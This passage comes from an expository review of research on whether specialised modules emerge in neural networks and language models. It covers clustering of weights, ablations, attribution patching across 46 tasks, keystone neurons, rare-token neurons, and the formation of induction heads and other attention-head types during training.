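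Competition of this kind can collapse. A module that responds slightly more strongly receives more images, learns more from them and then wins even more often, until the other modules are idle. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added a term to the loss that doesn't use the images' labels. It rewards a clear winner for each image and equal use of the modules across many images.

On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, used the same module about three times as often as they would by chance. When all the modules stayed active during training, they also developed different responses, but they relied on each other and did not work well alone, so specialised responses are not enough to make a module self-contained.

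Rossigneux and Haroun also discuss an earlier method that penalises weights between predefined groups. It made the wiring modular, but they say it lowered accuracy and did not reliably make the groups more specialised. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's result, although with this method training itself produced the modular wiring.

The evidence is circular if training directly rewards the property that researchers later measure. In *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) divided the units of recurrent networks into subgroups before training, then trained the subgroups to share as little information as possible. The networks performed well on a task with two independent memories and on another that required separating two mixed signals, and the subgroups developed distinct activity. This functional division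 appeared in correlations before the weights became modular.

Tomoda and colleagues infer that functional specialisation probably drives the structural change. But their penalty acts directly on the activity, and low correlation between the subgroups is close to what it rewards. The order in which the two kinds of modularity appear might therefore be different under a penalty on the wiring. How much each method specifies in advance varies considerably:

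| Study | What the researchers fixed | What the added pressure rewards | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Positions on a grid | Few, weak and short connections | Whether units with similar functions are neighbours |
| Shi and colleagues | Separate outputs for each rule | Small weights | Whether a weight mainly affects one rule |
| Qian and colleagues | Separate inputs and outputs for each function | Low activity in units with large outgoing weights | Groups in the connections |
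| Rossigneux and Haroun | The number of modules | One active module per image, with balanced use | Whether image classes predict the active module |
| Tomoda and colleagues | The subgroups | Little shared information between subgroups | Correlations and connections between units |

The evidence is most informative where the last column shows more than the previous one. Liu and colleagues' penalty does not refer to the units' functions, and Rossigneux and Haroun's does not refer to image classes, so training did not directly reward either result. In Qian and colleagues' study, the groups also changed when the task changed, although the penalty stayed the same.

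All of these methods still need tuning. Wiring costs require a choice of distance and strength, noise can outweigh the signal, and competition needs a balancing term to prevent collapse. Balanced use can be a poor assumption if some kinds of input are more common or harder than others. Rossigneux and Haroun partly address this by letting the modules compete for units within a fixed total. This barely changed accuracy and made the modules more closely related to the image classes.

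## Do large trained networks contain specialised groups of neurons?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers knew which parts to look for because they had designed the task or chosen the modules. With a large network trained on photographs or text, researchers don't know this in advance. They have to find candidate groups first, and their search method partly determines what counts as a group.

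### Clusters in the wiring

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a trained network as a graph. Each unit is a node, and the strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. They divided the units into groups and measured how separate the groups are by the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W_i / V_i

W_i is the total strength of the connections between group i and the rest of the network. V_i is the sum of the connection strengths at each of the group's units, so connections inside the group count twice. Suppose two groups each have internal connections of total strength 8, and connections of total strength 4 join them. Then V_i is 2 × 8 + 4 = 20 for each group, and the n-cut is 4/20 + 4/20 = 0.4. Dividing by the number of groups gives 0.2, the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it.

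Finding the best division is impractical in a large graph, so they used a standard approximation called spectral clustering, usually with 12 groups. A low n-cut may only mean that the network has a few strong connections and many weak ones, which also makes a graph easy to divide. They therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, which preserves the strengths but destroys their arrangement. The table shows results for networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, trained on handwritten digits. Pruning removed 90% of the weights.

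| Training | Strength leading out of groups, trained network | Same, shuffled networks | Runs that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.5% | 84.7% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 83.1% | 85.8% | 5 of 5 |
| Standard, then pruning | 74.0% | 76.5% | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout, then pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty, then pruning | 83.9% | 22.7% | 0 of 5 |

Even in the fourth row, the groups are far from isolated, with about 70% of their connection strength leading outside them. Pruning lowers the n-cut partly by making the graph sparser, which lowers it in the shuffled networks too. Dropout does more to arrange the connections into groups. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, an earlier paper from 2020, points out that one might expect dropout to reduce grouping, because it discourages units from relying on a few others. A possible reason, based on Qian and colleagues'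 later analysis, is that dropout adds the kind of activity-dependent noise that favoured separate groups in their networks. They also found that an L1 penalty can produce sparse wiring without groups, which is consistent with its failure here.

Filan and colleagues tested whether gradient updates alone produce clusters by training networks on images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks couldn't learn the labels and were no more clusterable than their shuffled versions. With 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and were more clusterable than all their shuffled versions. Their average n-cut was 8.75, close to the 8.88 for networks trained on real digits. The clusters therefore depend on learning, but they needn't correspond to meaningful subtasks, because random labels have none.

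The task had some influence. Some networks were given two digits side by side and had to output the last digit of their sum, so they could process the two halves separately. After pruning, these networks beat their shuffled versions by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for networks given two images of the same digit. With images of clothing, the margins were 3.4 and 2.9 points.

Convolutional networks gave weaker results. Pruning never made small ones more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves. Each of six large classifiers trained on ImageNet was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled versions, but only by 0.3 to 5 percentage points.

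### From clusters to functions

A cluster of strongly connected neurons may have no distinct function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) therefore adds two tests to spectral clustering. The first measures a cluster's importance by lesioning it. The second measures its coherence using feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates chosen units. Comparisons with random groups of units gave evidence of local specialisation in a range of networks. Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022), in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, report that image classifiers up to ImageNet scale are often both clusterable and locally specialised. However, importance and coherence are only proxies, since a cluster could score well on both without performing an identifiable step of the task.

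In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) tested whether a network's weights reflected the known structure of its task. Two of the task's four outputs depended only on inputs 1 and 2, and the other two only on inputs 3 and 4. For each input-output pair, they multiplied the absolute weights along every connecting path and added up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, these sums were clearly lower for unrelated pairs than for related ones. With two or three hidden layers, the sums for unrelated pairs were not clearly lower, although the networks solved the task perfectly.

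The unrelated inputs can't have influenced the answers much, so the effects of those strong paths must largely have cancelled out. Using absolute values of the weights hides this cancellation, so a weight graph can miss a functional division. After repeated pruning and retraining, the wiring did match the task. But retraining also changes the weights, so pruning may have created the division instead of revealing it.

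### Masks that isolate one function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from a trained network's functions instead of its wiring. They learned a mask, a list that gives each weight a one if a chosen function needs it and a zero if not. One of their example networks adds or multiplies two numbers and reports the last two digits, so 75 + 85 gives 60 and 43 × 25 gives 75. A mask for addition has to preserve the network's sums but not its products.

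If a network separates its functions, the masks for addition and multiplication should share few weights. If it also reuses its parts, the mask for adding one pair of inputs should resemble the mask for adding another pair.

Later work cites the study as evidence that separate parts sometimes emerge without anyone building them in, but reuse of those parts was much less successful. Patil and colleagues cite the study for the finding that a network has to relearn an operation to apply it to different inputs, because the flow of data through the network is fixed. Units that have learned to add the first pair of numbers receive the second pair through other weights, if at all. To reuse those units, the network would also have to learn to route the second pair to them. Saxe and colleagues' routing experiment did show reuse, but the researchers had supplied the gates and the shared hidden layer.

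To use masks, researchers must know the functions in advance. A successful mask also doesn't prove that the original network used those weights in the same way, because large random networks can contain subnetworks that perform well without any training of their weights.

### Groups of co-active units in transformers

Another approach is to group units that behave alike. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) point out in *Clustering units in neural networks* that this requires deciding what makes two units functionally similar. They might respond to the same inputs, for example, or have the same effect on later layers.

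In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to the feed-forward layers of the language model T5. These layers have the same form as the small network described earlier, except that each unit has a list of output weights. The researchers used correlations between units to divide each layer into 16 groups, without changing what the model computes.

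They then tested how well each unit's activity predicts the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems. Of these, 529 involve distinguishing two senses of a word, 39 involve judging whether a statement of fact is correct, and eight come from standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each problem, they selected the 1% of units in a layer that predicted the answer best. The table gives the share of groups that contain significantly more of these units than expected by chance.

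| Kind of problem | Groups of correlated units | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| Word senses | 34% | 25% |
| Facts | 21% | 6% |
| Language tasks | 12% | 0.7% |

The random groups exceed chance so often because the statistical test assumes the problems are independent, but the same units predict many of them. The difference between the columns is therefore more informative than the significance of any single group. This difference is large for facts and tasks but modest for word senses. Zhang and colleagues also found units that performed well on more than one kind of problem.

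For the ablations, they divided the layers into 96 smaller groups and added noise to those whose units best predicted the answers in four language tasks. Adding noise to 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups, reduced average accuracy by nearly 30%, roughly to the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five tasks that they had not used to select the groups. When they added noise to more than 6% of the units, targeting whole groups reduced accuracy more than targeting the same number of individually selected units.

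They conclude that the units in a group cooperate. Redundancy could also explain the result, because disturbing a whole group affects both a unit and its substitutes, as with units 1 and 2 in the invented table at the beginning. The result also isn't a double dissociation, because they didn't test whether the disturbed model could still distinguish word senses or recognise facts.

They also studied the Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model whose feed-forward units belong to separate experts from the start. Removing the experts most closely linked to a task had little effect here. Average performance after further training was 72.8, compared with 73.2 for the intact model. With only those experts, it was 74.5.

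### Which becomes stable first, the group or the unit?

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on saved versions of both models from different stages of pre-training, the initial training on a large collection of text. For each problem, they ranked the groups by how well their units predicted the answer and compared the ranking with the one from the next saved version. The correlation between consecutive rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for groups and about 75% for individual units. They interpret this to mean that a transformer first forms coarse modules and then refines what the units within them do.

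Averaging many units removes noise, so a ranking of groups should be more stable than a ranking of individual units even if no modules exist. To control for this, they also ranked random groups, which stabilised later than the real ones. This only partly solves the problem, because random groups have nearly equal averages and small changes easily reorder them, while the averages of groups of similar units differ more. In T5, the groups were also defined at the end of training, so the analysis can't show whether the same units would have formed groups earlier.

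### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The 2023 study used models that are small by current standards, and its grouping method works only for transformers with ReLU units. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. It identified the most important units for each of 46 tasks separately, without grouping the units beforehand, and then checked which tasks had important units in common.

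The tasks cover language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, four domains that neuroscientists associate with different networks in the human brain. Each task consists of pairs of similar inputs with different answers. For example, "132 − 129 =" is paired with "130 − 129 =", and a story about someone who won a competition is paired with a version in which the person lost. The researchers kept only pairs for which the model got both answers right.

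Testing 1.3 to 2.5 million units one at a time would be slow, so they used attribution patching, which estimates every unit's effect at once:

score = (z − z′) · ∂m/∂z

Here z is the unit's activity on the original input, z′ its activity on the alternative, and m measures how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. If z is 2.0, z′ is 0.5 and m rises by 0.3 per unit of activity, the score is 0.45. The score estimates how much the preference would weaken if the unit's activity changed from z to z′. A unit scores zero if its activity is the same on both inputs or if the answer doesn't depend on it.

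For each task, they selected the top 0.1% of units and measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks from the same domain and 3.0% for tasks from different domains. This means two tasks share about 23% of their selected units if they are from the same domain and about 6% if they are not. Random sets of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05%, so even tasks from different domains share far more units than chance would produce. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone largely recovered the four domains.

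They then took the units selected for one task and, while the model performed a second task, replaced their activities with those produced by the second task's alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on the domain's other tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
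|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language and formal reasoning form a clear double dissociation. For social reasoning, the difference between the last two columns is not statistically significant. Formal reasoning has the most weight in the overall average, because its 20 tasks supply about two thirds of all pairs within a domain. If every domain counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9. Some of these 20 tasks are also very similar, such as the same kind of sum written in digits and in words.

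### Does the method create the groups?

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, an older model with 124 million parameters, to check whether the datasets or the method could produce this pattern by themselves. GPT-2 got both members of a pair right in 77% of cases for language but only 3 to 9% for the three kinds of reasoning. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time, and GPT-2 did worse than that on reasoning because it usually preferred the same answer for both inputs.

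In GPT-2, the overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was only marginally significant. If the datasets alone produced the groups, the groups should have appeared in GPT-2 too. But GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't separate the effects of ability and size. An early training stage of one of the large models would be a closer control.

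The groups might also reflect what the texts are about. Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so a model could use similar units within each domain without any specialised reasoning. Han and colleagues therefore grouped the tasks by how similar their wording and meaning were, and scored each grouping from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match with the four domains). Grouping by unit overlap scored 0.78. The best measure of meaning, which compares whole sentences, scored 0.39, and the input representations of words in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the large models, scored 0.04.

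When they predicted the overlap between two tasks from both domain and similarity of meaning, domain still had an effect. The effect was much smaller with whole-sentence similarity (0.14) than with the other measures (0.38 to 0.47), so meaning may explain much of the pattern.

These controls compare the prompts but do not compare the answers. The attribution scores come from the last position before the answer, where some units, like the six "an" units in Llama, may simply promote certain words. Two tasks that both have numbers as answers, or both have names of emotions, could therefore share such units even if they require different reasoning.

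### How much do the models depend on these units?

A loss of 25.9 points doesn't mean that the models need these units to that extent. The replacement activities come from an input with a different correct answer, so they steer the model towards a wrong answer. Han and colleagues compared this with two less misleading replacements in Qwen2.5-32B:

| Domain | Activity from the alternative input | Average activity | Zero |
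|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

The losses within a domain are still larger than those in other domains, which are at most 0.7 points for the last two columns. But the model retains most of its ability without the selected units. These units carry information specific to a domain, and other units can apparently perform much of the same function.

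Earlier work also found less clear results for reasoning than for language. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) used a localiser, a method from neuroscience that compares activity under two conditions, such as reading sentences and reading lists of meaningless words. According to Han and colleagues, the localiser identified units with a causal role in language but gave mixed results for reasoning.

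The two methods select different units. A localiser selects units by a difference in their activity, while attribution patching also requires that difference to affect the answer, so it may find reasoning units that a localiser misses. But even with attribution patching, language is the most separate domain and social reasoning the least certain, so the two studies differ less than their headline results suggest.

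Han and colleagues argue that the similarity to the brain makes modularity a plausible general principle of intelligent systems. Brains save energy by keeping most neurons inactive, but a language model's loss doesn't penalise active units, so specialisation can't require pressure to save energy. They suggest that separate units prevent different computations from interfering with each other, though they don't test this. They also concede that nobody has measured brain activity for many of their tasks, so how they assign tasks to brain networks is partly a hypothesis.

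### What the top 0.1% leaves out

The separation between domains depends strongly on how many units the analysis includes:

| Units selected for each task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Larger sets overlap more by chance, but two random 5% sets would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the 10.2% in the last row reflects units that matter for several domains. Ablations also show that the most strongly attributed units are specialised, while many of the units below them serve several domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 0.1% of units lowered scores by 18.3 points in the domain they were selected for and by 2.0 points in other domains. Replacing the top 5% lowered scores by 43.0 and 16.6 points, respectively.

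The analysis covers only feed-forward units, not the attention layers. It would also miss functions that can be separated only as directions in a layer's activity, such as the sum and the difference of two units' activities. And it excludes any unit whose activity is nearly the same on both inputs of a pair, however important that unit is to the model. The units that Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3-0.6B carried a steady signal of this kind.

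### Tiny sets that every task needs

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for the units that such comparisons tend to miss. They gave language models four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and several languages, and selected the units among the most active on all four. They then switched off more and more of these units, starting with the most active, until the model's abilities collapsed. They call the resulting sets keystone neurons.

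Ji and colleagues switched off 90 units in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.0072% of the total, and its scores on four standard tests fell to zero. Switching off 90 random units lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, only from 71.3% to 70.6%. Repeating the search with other prompts of the same four kinds found largely the same units. The number 90 isn't comparable with the counts in Han and colleagues' study because Ji and colleagues count every row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in the attention layers.

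Replacing the activities of the 90 units with their averages also reduced every score to zero. Their exact activity at each word therefore matters, even though it varies little relative to its average. In Yavuz's experiment, by contrast, activities from other questions worked almost as well as the original ones.

Guessing on MMLU's four options would give about 25%, so the damaged models that scored zero must have failed to produce usable answers, which doesn't show that they had lost all their knowledge. In Qwen3-8B, switching off the keystone neurons reduced the same scores to zero but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 15.7 to 19.5. The random control also did damage in this model, lowering accuracy on a mathematics test from 94% to 64%.

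The procedure adds units until the model fails, so failure is expected, and the notable result is how few units it takes. This result is compatible with specialised groups for language and reasoning, because those groups may all depend on a small set of shared units. The two studies select for nearly opposite properties. One selects units whose activity changes between similar inputs, and the other selects units whose activity stays high across very different inputs.

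## When do specialised parts appear in the training of language models?

Most of the experiments on language models described so far tested finished models, so they can show that a unit has a role but not when it acquired that role. The study of T5 was an exception, and the model's groups of units seemed to settle before its individual units did.

### Following a model through its checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one point in training. Researchers run the same test, such as ablating one unit, on each checkpoint. A unit keeps its place in the layer throughout a training run, so researchers can follow it from one checkpoint to the next.

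Researchers can't follow a unit from one training run into another with a different random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights. Permutation symmetry makes the numbering of units arbitrary, so unit 12 in one run has no particular relation to unit 12 in another. To compare seeds, researchers have to match units by what they do, or compare when a role first appears anywhere in the model. Many use Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Its smaller models come with 154 checkpoints and nine seeds each.

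A sudden change in a measurement between checkpoints need not mean that the weights changed suddenly. Suppose part of a model distributes a total weight of 1 over 100 earlier tokens, only one of which is useful. If s is the useful token's score minus the score of each of the others, its weight is e^s / (e^s + 99). Raising s at a constant rate gives:

| Score difference s | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
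| Weight on the useful token | 1% | 7% | 36% | 80% | 97% |

Most of the increase occurs between s = 2 and s = 6. An ability that depends on several parts can also appear suddenly. If its strength is the product of three parts' strengths, it rises from 0.125 to 0.51 as each part's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

Plotting training steps on a logarithmic axis makes late changes look even more abrupt, because the 9,000 steps from 1,000 to 10,000 take up the same space as the nine steps from 1 to 10. The weights can also change while the measurement stays flat, as happens during the plateaus in the training of two-layer networks.

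### Neurons that affect rare tokens

Some tokens appear very often in a language model's training data and others only rarely. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for units that specialise in predicting the rare ones. They examined the last feed-forward layer of Pythia and GPT-2 models, and counted a token as rare if it was a correctly spelled English word from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. They replaced one unit's activity at a time with its average and measured

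influence = average of |loss after the replacement − original loss|

Because of the absolute value, a unit can be influential by making rare tokens either more or less probable. The researchers then ranked the units by influence and found three regimes:

| Regime | Share of units | How influence depends on rank |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 1.7% | Higher than the power law predicts |
| Power law | about 11% | Proportional to rank^(−κ) |
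| Rapid decay | 87.4% | Falls faster than the power law |

If κ were 2, the unit ranked 200th would have a quarter of the influence of the unit ranked 100th. In a layer of 4,096 units, the plateau would contain about 70 units. Despite the plateau's name, influence within it falls with rank about as steeply as in the power-law regime, but from a higher level.

The regimes, which Liu and colleagues call phases, are ranges in a ranking of units rather than stages of training. At early checkpoints, the power law also describes the most influential units. The influence of these units then gradually rises above what the power law predicts, and the plateau grows to include more of them.

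A follow-up paper, *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), ranked the units by their influence on common tokens and found no plateau, so ranking units is unlikely to produce a plateau automatically. But this compares only the shapes of the two rankings, and the same unit could be near the top of both.

### How the weights of these neurons differ

Liu and colleagues also looked for differences in the weights. For a group of units, they calculated the matrix of inner products between the units' weight vectors and then its eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue means that many of the weight vectors have a strong component in the same direction. They summarised the k largest eigenvalues, λ_1 to λ_k, by the Hill exponent:

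α = 1 / average of ln(λ_i / λ_k)

A low α means that the largest eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, which is called a heavy tail. For example, α is 0.96 for eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1, but 2.8 for eigenvalues of 2, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.

| Model | Units that boost rare tokens | Units that suppress rare tokens | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| Pythia-410M | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
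| GPT-2 Small | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

The exponents fluctuated across checkpoints, but after an initial period they stayed lower for the rare-token units than for random ones. In the theory the team uses to interpret them, values below 2 are typically a sign of specialisation. Only three of the ten rare-token groups in the table have exponents below 2, and none of those three is in a Pythia model.

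The ablations are interventions, so they are evidence that the units affect predictions of rare tokens. The link between specialisation and heavy tails is only a correlation. Heavy-tailed weights might help units specialise, specialisation might produce heavy tails, or a third factor might cause both.

Since 87.4% of the units have very little influence on rare tokens, a random comparison group consists mostly of such units. The gap in α may therefore separate influential units from those with little influence, regardless of which tokens they influence. Units that matter for common tokens would be a better comparison. To test whether the weight statistics cause the plateau, researchers would have to alter them during training and see whether the plateau still forms.

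It is also unclear whether the rare-token units act as a group. The main text of *Emergent Specialization* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between their activities, compared with 0.03 for random units. Its appendix reports correlations of only 0.004 to 0.052, and in GPT-2 Large the random units were slightly more correlated than the rare-token units. Steady activity that two units share raises their cosine similarity but not their correlation, which might explain part of the discrepancy.

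The follow-up looked for clusters of units with related activity. Across all five models, the modularity score Q was 0.27 to 0.39 for plateau units and 0.15 to 0.19 for random ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only one model. Liu and colleagues conclude that plateau units are distributed and do not form a module, although the scores are also compatible with weak clustering. *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) used a different version of the score and found no significant difference between plateau and random units. It describes its findings as correlational and leaves how plateau units develop during training to future work.

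### Induction heads

A feed-forward unit processes each token's position separately. Attention heads, the other main components of a transformer, move information between positions. For each token, a head distributes a total weight of 1 over that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from them in proportion to their weights. The head "attends to" the tokens with large weights. Permutation symmetry also applies to the heads in a layer, so they are a second kind of interchangeable unit that can specialise.

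An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before. Suppose the text so far is "plum tin fox plum". Two heads in different layers make "tin" a more likely next token:

1. At the position of "tin", a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to "plum" and adds the information that "plum" came just before.
2. At the second "plum", the induction head attends to the position that carries this information, which is "tin", and raises the probability of "tin".

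This works for random tokens, so the model doesn't need to have learned that "tin" often follows "plum". An ordinary transformer with one layer can't do it, because the second head needs the output of the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. It measured in-context learning (the ability to use earlier text to predict later text) by how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 units of loss between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4, a model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. The advantage then stayed almost constant, and its final level was similar for models of very different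 sizes.

Induction heads formed in the same period, when the loss curve had a small bump. The models' predictions changed as the mechanism would suggest. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys". They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

### Do induction heads cause the jump?

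The shared timing does not by itself show that the formation of induction heads caused the improvement, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might at this point gain a general ability to combine operations from different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at once. They also had only 15 checkpoints for the large models, so changes that happened at different times could appear simultaneous.

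The researchers therefore changed the architecture so that a head could mix information about each token with information about the one before it, without relying on a previous-token head. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training than they had with the original architecture. Ablations gave stronger evidence that induction heads matter, because removing them from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not have ablations for the largest models, and there is still disagreement about how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning in general.

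### The parts that have to form first

To investigate why induction heads form so abruptly, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a two-layer transformer on an artificial task. The input was two labelled images followed by a third image from one of the two classes, and the network had to give the matching label. Labels were random for each example, so the network couldn't memorise them.

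The network first plateaued at 50% accuracy, where it chose between the two labels it had been given. Its accuracy then rose suddenly to almost 100% as induction heads formed. To find out what the jump depended on, Singh and colleagues used clamping, which holds chosen activations at set values throughout training. Unlike ablating a finished network, clamping affects how the network learns.

Researchers identified three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly and whose interaction may produce the jump. One part copies the correct label to the output. Other researchers had often assumed that copying was easy and concentrated on how the circuit finds the matching item. A sudden gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence for a sudden change in a particular head, since several gradual changes may all have to go far enough before accuracy jumps.

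The network also formed more induction heads than it needed. The strongest of the eight second-layer heads reached about 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together did the same without it. When the team trained the network with only one of these heads active, every head could learn the task, but the jump came later. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first and strongest in the full network, as one would expect from a race between units. But the second head to emerge in the full network was one of the slower ones when trained alone, so its timing depended on the other heads as well as on its own starting weights.

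### Measuring how heads become different

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, followed all the heads of a two-layer language model without feed-forward layers. Their measure estimates how much information is needed to specify a head's weights precisely enough to keep the loss low. They keep the rest of the model fixed and vary the head's weights at random around their current values, favouring settings with a low loss. The refined local learning coefficient is then

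λ = nβ · (average loss with varied weights − loss with current weights)

where n is the number of text examples and β controls how strongly the variation favours a low loss. If nβ is 1,000 and the variation raises the average loss from 3.000 to 3.012, λ is 12.

The coefficient depends more on how many directions of change affect the loss than on how strongly each one does. Suppose the loss rises with the square of the change in d directions and stays constant in all the others. In a steeper direction, the loss rises faster but the random variation stays closer to the current weights, and these two effects cancel. Ignoring an extra term that keeps the variation local, λ = d/2 however steep the d directions are. A head that has memorised many separate patterns should therefore have a higher coefficient than a head that performs one simple operation.

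The estimation method assumes that the loss is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training. Wang and colleagues trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than their exact values.

### Which types of head appear, and in what order?

At first, all the heads in a layer had similar coefficients. Their curves then separated, and sorting the curves by shape recovered four types that the researchers had identified independently from the heads' behaviour:

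- Previous-token heads attend to the token just before the current one.
- Current-token heads attend to the current token itself.
- Induction heads continue repeated sequences.
- Multigram heads help to predict common sequences of tokens, which may have gaps. In the second layer, those with higher coefficients tended to have memorised more sequences.

The model first learned which token commonly follows another, and then longer sequences. Previous-token heads came next, followed by induction heads, which had to come later because they need the information that previous-token heads supply. Current-token heads have no separate stage in this account.

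Some heads changed roles during training. After 8,500 training steps, heads that would later become previous-token, current-token or induction heads were still helping to predict simple sequences. Some multigram heads in the first layer lost part of what they had memorised and began to support multigram heads in the second layer, which now handled harder patterns such as closing nested brackets. Ablations confirmed that one second-layer head depended on these first-layer heads for nested brackets by this stage.

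Heads of the same type also diverged. The model's two induction heads had nearly equal coefficients at the end of training, but when Wang and colleagues calculated the loss on computer code alone, one had a clearly higher coefficient. Ablating that head mostly damaged predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. This supports the idea that the data continue to shape a head after it has acquired its general role.

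### Do order and timing hold in other models?

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) measured how much each attention head attends to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia model, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size was trained nine times with different random seeds. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. In the larger models, this attention started to increase slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

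The induction heads in Olsson and colleagues' models formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which fits the order that Wang and colleagues found. But those were different models, so the comparison doesn't test the order within one training run.

The curves from two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for runs of different sizes. Any two curves that start low and end high correlate strongly, so the shared onset is more informative than these correlations. Trott used 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps, so the later timing is less precise. He measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models' performance depends on those heads.

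*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) gives similar evidence for a more complex role, interpreting ambiguous words. Heads that may help with this appeared at similar times in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M, although the main comparison used only one training run of each size.

### The same roles in different heads

Which heads took on a role varied more across runs than when they did so. In Pythia-14M, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in the third layer in some runs and the fourth in others. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested what heads do as well as where they are. It describes a 51-million-parameter model trained with six seeds on simple stories and a task of retrieving a key from earlier in the text. All six runs learned the task.

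In one run, ablating four heads reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while ablating four random heads in the same layer had no effect. Ablating the heads that were important in one run had no effect in the others. The role recurred across runs, but in different heads. Because the numbering of heads is arbitrary, this would happen even if all six runs had learned the same mechanism, so the result does not show that the mechanism varies.

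Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched attention heads across training runs by behaviour rather than by index number in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. For each head, they found the head in the same layer of another run with the most similar attention weights across a set of texts. They then averaged this similarity over 50 runs for small models and five for models the size of GPT-2 Small.

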